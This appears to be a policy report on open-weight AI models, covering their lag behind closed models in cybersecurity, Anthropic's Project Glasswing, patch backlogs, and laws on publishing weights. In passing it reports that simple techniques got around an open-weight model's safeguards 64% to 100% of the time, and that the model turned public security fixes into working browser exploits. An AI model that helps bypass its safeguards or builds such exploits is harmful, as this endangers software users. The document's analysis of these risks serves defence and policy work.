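Open-weight models' lag behind closed models is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index was then Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose 160 points fell between the 157 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored in March and the 162 GPT-5.5 scored in April. The lag was about two months shorter when Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and Epoch AI made the estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public.

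In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten in 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, it got no further than a model almost seven months older. AISI relies less on the network test because it has few such networks.

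| Source | What it compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall ability | December 2026 | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | Since January 2026 | Four months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | Six to seven months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | Four to seven months |

Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If defenders get early access to such a model, they have more time than these figures suggest.

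### The five months after Mythos Preview

Anthropic used this kind of head start in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to about 50 partners under Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software. Some observers soon thought that one company's restraint no longer mattered, and Uren (2026) argued this in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

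About five months after the announcement, Anthropic's own researchers wrote that comparable models had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. This figure counts only flaws found, though Zapier's account conflated them with flaws fixed. Anthropic also searched open-source software, and by May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain it, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

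The backlog then grew. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company VulnCheck of Anthropic's public figures from November 2. Anthropic listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 of them, or 0.6%, as fixed. Many of the findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 distinct flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 15 new fixes since September. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

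These figures understate what the partners achieved. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the work, while companies like Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without adding to Anthropic's list. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than all the fixes on that list. The total number of fixes is therefore unknown, but in open-source software the head start clearly led to many more flaws being found than fixed.

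In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. Lambert expected more attacks but no sudden change in risk, and cited how little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. After a series of severe flaws and reported break-ins in October, Lambert largely stood by the claim but admitted being nervous about it.

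GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of that claim because defenders had five months to prepare for it. If its release did little damage, the danger may have been exaggerated, or the preparation may have worked. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by testing GLM-5.3 on versions of the software from before the partners' fixes and counting how many of the fixed flaws it can find and exploit.

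### What defenders could do in six months

The bottleneck in Project Glasswing suggests that finding flaws faster would not help much. Suppose maintainers can repair *r* flaws a month, users take *d* months to install each repair, and attackers get a comparable open-weight model after *L* months. Defenders then close *r*(*L* − *d*) flaws before attackers get the model, as long as there are enough known flaws.

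If defenders repair 500 flaws a month, installation takes two months and the lag is six months, they close 500 × 4 = 2,000 flaws in time. If the lag shrinks to four months, the number halves to 1,000, because installation still takes two months. With a six-month lag, doubling the repair rate would raise the number to 4,000, as would extending the lag to ten months at the original rate. A developer that withholds a model can therefore achieve more by also paying for repairs, and a government can help speed up repairs even if it has no power over the model.

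Organizations can also use the time to protect themselves against flaws that nobody has found. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, two-factor authentication and complete activity logs, none of which depends on a patch for a specific flaw. Six months would help less against a biological threat if, as Amodei fears, a defense takes years to develop.

### If other developers also withhold

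The head start from withholding weights lasts until anyone publishes comparable ones, so its length depends on the fastest developer that does not withhold. Suppose one developer withholds a model and four others could publish comparable weights after 6, 7, 12 and 18 months. If the first developer acts alone, it gains 6 months. If the fastest of the four also withholds, the gain is 7 months, and if all but the slowest do, it is 18. A partial agreement may therefore add almost no time if it leaves out one fast developer.

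Raschka's figures suggest that Chinese developers currently have more effect than American ones on how far open-weight models lag behind closed models. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If American law had stopped every American developer from publishing weights, the overall lag would still have been 93 days, because the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. If Chinese developers had kept their best weights closed instead, the lag could have risen to as much as 177 days.

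Those figures are based on the assumption that nobody else changes their behavior. Developers that withhold even hosted access might also slow their rivals, since anyone distilling the model would have fewer answers to copy. But ordinary customers would lose all access to the model.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an earlier attempt to gain time. In February 2019 the company published only a version with 124 million weights. It held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it for phishing, misleading news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

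OpenAI used the nine months to study each version with outside researchers. Readers in one study gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Another group found that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

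The head start lasted less than the full nine months, because in August two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-weight version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI could still use the remaining months to learn, but it could no longer prevent people from getting a model of that size.

### What the law says about weights

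Article 53 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model's weights under a free and open license, together with information about its architecture and use. The exception does not apply to models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, but the Act does not forbid them to publish the weights.

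A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on their models. It also lifts the commitment to guard against theft when a model is less capable than one that anyone can download. How long a European developer must protect its weights under the code therefore depends on how far downloadable models lag behind its own.

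California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, but the law does not stop them from publishing the weights.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt may therefore have no duty under this provision to report it, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

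The US government briefly controlled exports of weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The rule exempted open-weight models because US export law generally does not cover information that is already public. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open ones. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The government still has other export powers, and in June 2026 it used them to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's hosted models.

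In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the same department, had reported on open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. President Trump revoked the order that had called for the report in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. Some monitoring continues, such as a federal center's own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, published in September 2026. That month Mozilla, an advocate of openness, wrote in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

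China's 2023 rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, whether the model is open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* found that the rules mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, and focus less on the dangers of advanced models. Tse and colleagues report that more recent guidance from the standards committee TC260 recommends, but does not require, that developers of open models and the communities around them disclose risks and define prohibited uses.

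### Proposals in Washington

Three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026 would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is the only time a refusal can work for open weights.

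The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The liability addresses misalignment more than misuse, because a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank intends what it does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws.

American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The article describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees warn that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

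Such a ban could make the government less dependent on Chinese suppliers, but it would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals could keep using the same models after contractors had to stop. If the American alternatives had open weights, criminals would also have more models to choose from.

### What the law cannot do

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order affects only the service and downloads that the developer itself provides.

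A license cannot control anonymous users either. Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, yet researchers allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Meta could in theory sue a company that broke the license, but it would have to learn of the violation and find a court with jurisdiction over the company. Police have the same difficulty with a hacker who runs a private copy abroad. Hacking is already illegal in most countries, so another law against misusing a model would add little.

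A national law also does not bind foreign developers, and governments have not agreed on common rules. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, but their declaration did not address the particular risks of advanced models. The United States and Britain did not sign.

The law is most effective against organizations that authorities can find and penalize. A government can require a developer to test a model before publishing it, to protect unreleased weights and to report thefts. It can also regulate the companies whose products or services an attacker would need.

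### Screening DNA orders

Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a careful company compares the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer used a hosted AI model, a stolen one or none.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen their orders, but other companies have not. In 2024, a US government framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

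Screening software can also fall behind. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that several screening programs often missed toxins that AI had redesigned. Developers then updated the programs, and the updated versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the toxins, so they could not say how many of the missed designs would have been harmful. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA in-house, so no outside company sees what they make.

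Suppose companies that handle 80% of orders screen them and catch 95% of dangerous requests. A customer who makes a dangerous request to a company chosen at random has a 76% chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.95). Software that catches 99% would raise this only to about 79%, while universal screening with the old software would raise it to 95%. Unless screening is universal, a customer who looks for a company that does not screen can avoid detection however good the software is, which is a strong reason to require every company to screen by law.

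DNA screening does not help against chemical weapons, which governments try to prevent by controlling ingredients and equipment. It also cannot stop someone who already has a dangerous organism.

### Patching software before attackers read the fix

Patching also protects people regardless of who holds the weights, but open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to study it. To test what someone could do in that time, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

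Developers can shorten the interval by delivering updates sooner or publishing the code later. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website, so a working browser attack is only one step toward causing harm. But the price is low enough that many criminals could afford such an attack.

The software industry usually keeps a new flaw secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch is available, so that users have time to update. This custom assumes that attackers will not find the flaw in the meantime. AI models make that assumption less safe by helping attackers find flaws, and withholding more weights cannot reverse this once capable open-weight models exist.

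### Evidence for a ban, a delay or no rule

A ban on publishing the weights of some models would be justified if the harm were likely to be severe and to last longer than any delay. The best evidence would be a laboratory trial with trained scientists that found a large marginal risk. Specialists would also have to expect no adequate defense for years. Even then, a ban in one country would achieve little if a developer elsewhere was about to publish a comparable model, so its supporters need a realistic plan for involving other governments.

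Delaying a release makes more sense if defenders can finish useful work before comparable weights appear. A government could ask in advance for a list of that work, such as fixing the flaws the model has found in a particular set of programs, and publish progress each month. It could end the delay when the work was done or a rival released a similar model. If repairs stall, as they seem to have for open-source software in the fall of 2026, the government should first find more people to make them, since a longer delay would mostly add to the backlog.

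The case for no rule would be strong if the new model's marginal risk were small, or if defenses outside the model held up after similar releases. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic. This is mildly reassuring, but attackers with their own models may be using flaws that Anthropic never found. A better test would follow a fixed sample of hospitals, companies and public agencies and compare serious break-ins before and after each major release.

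The evidence may favor different rules for different dangers. A model could pose little enough hacking risk to publish but still contain too much knowledge about biological weapons. Because the same weights hold both, a developer can't publish the programming ability while holding back the biology. The decision to publish therefore has to be based on the more serious danger, unless the developer can permanently remove the knowledge that creates it.
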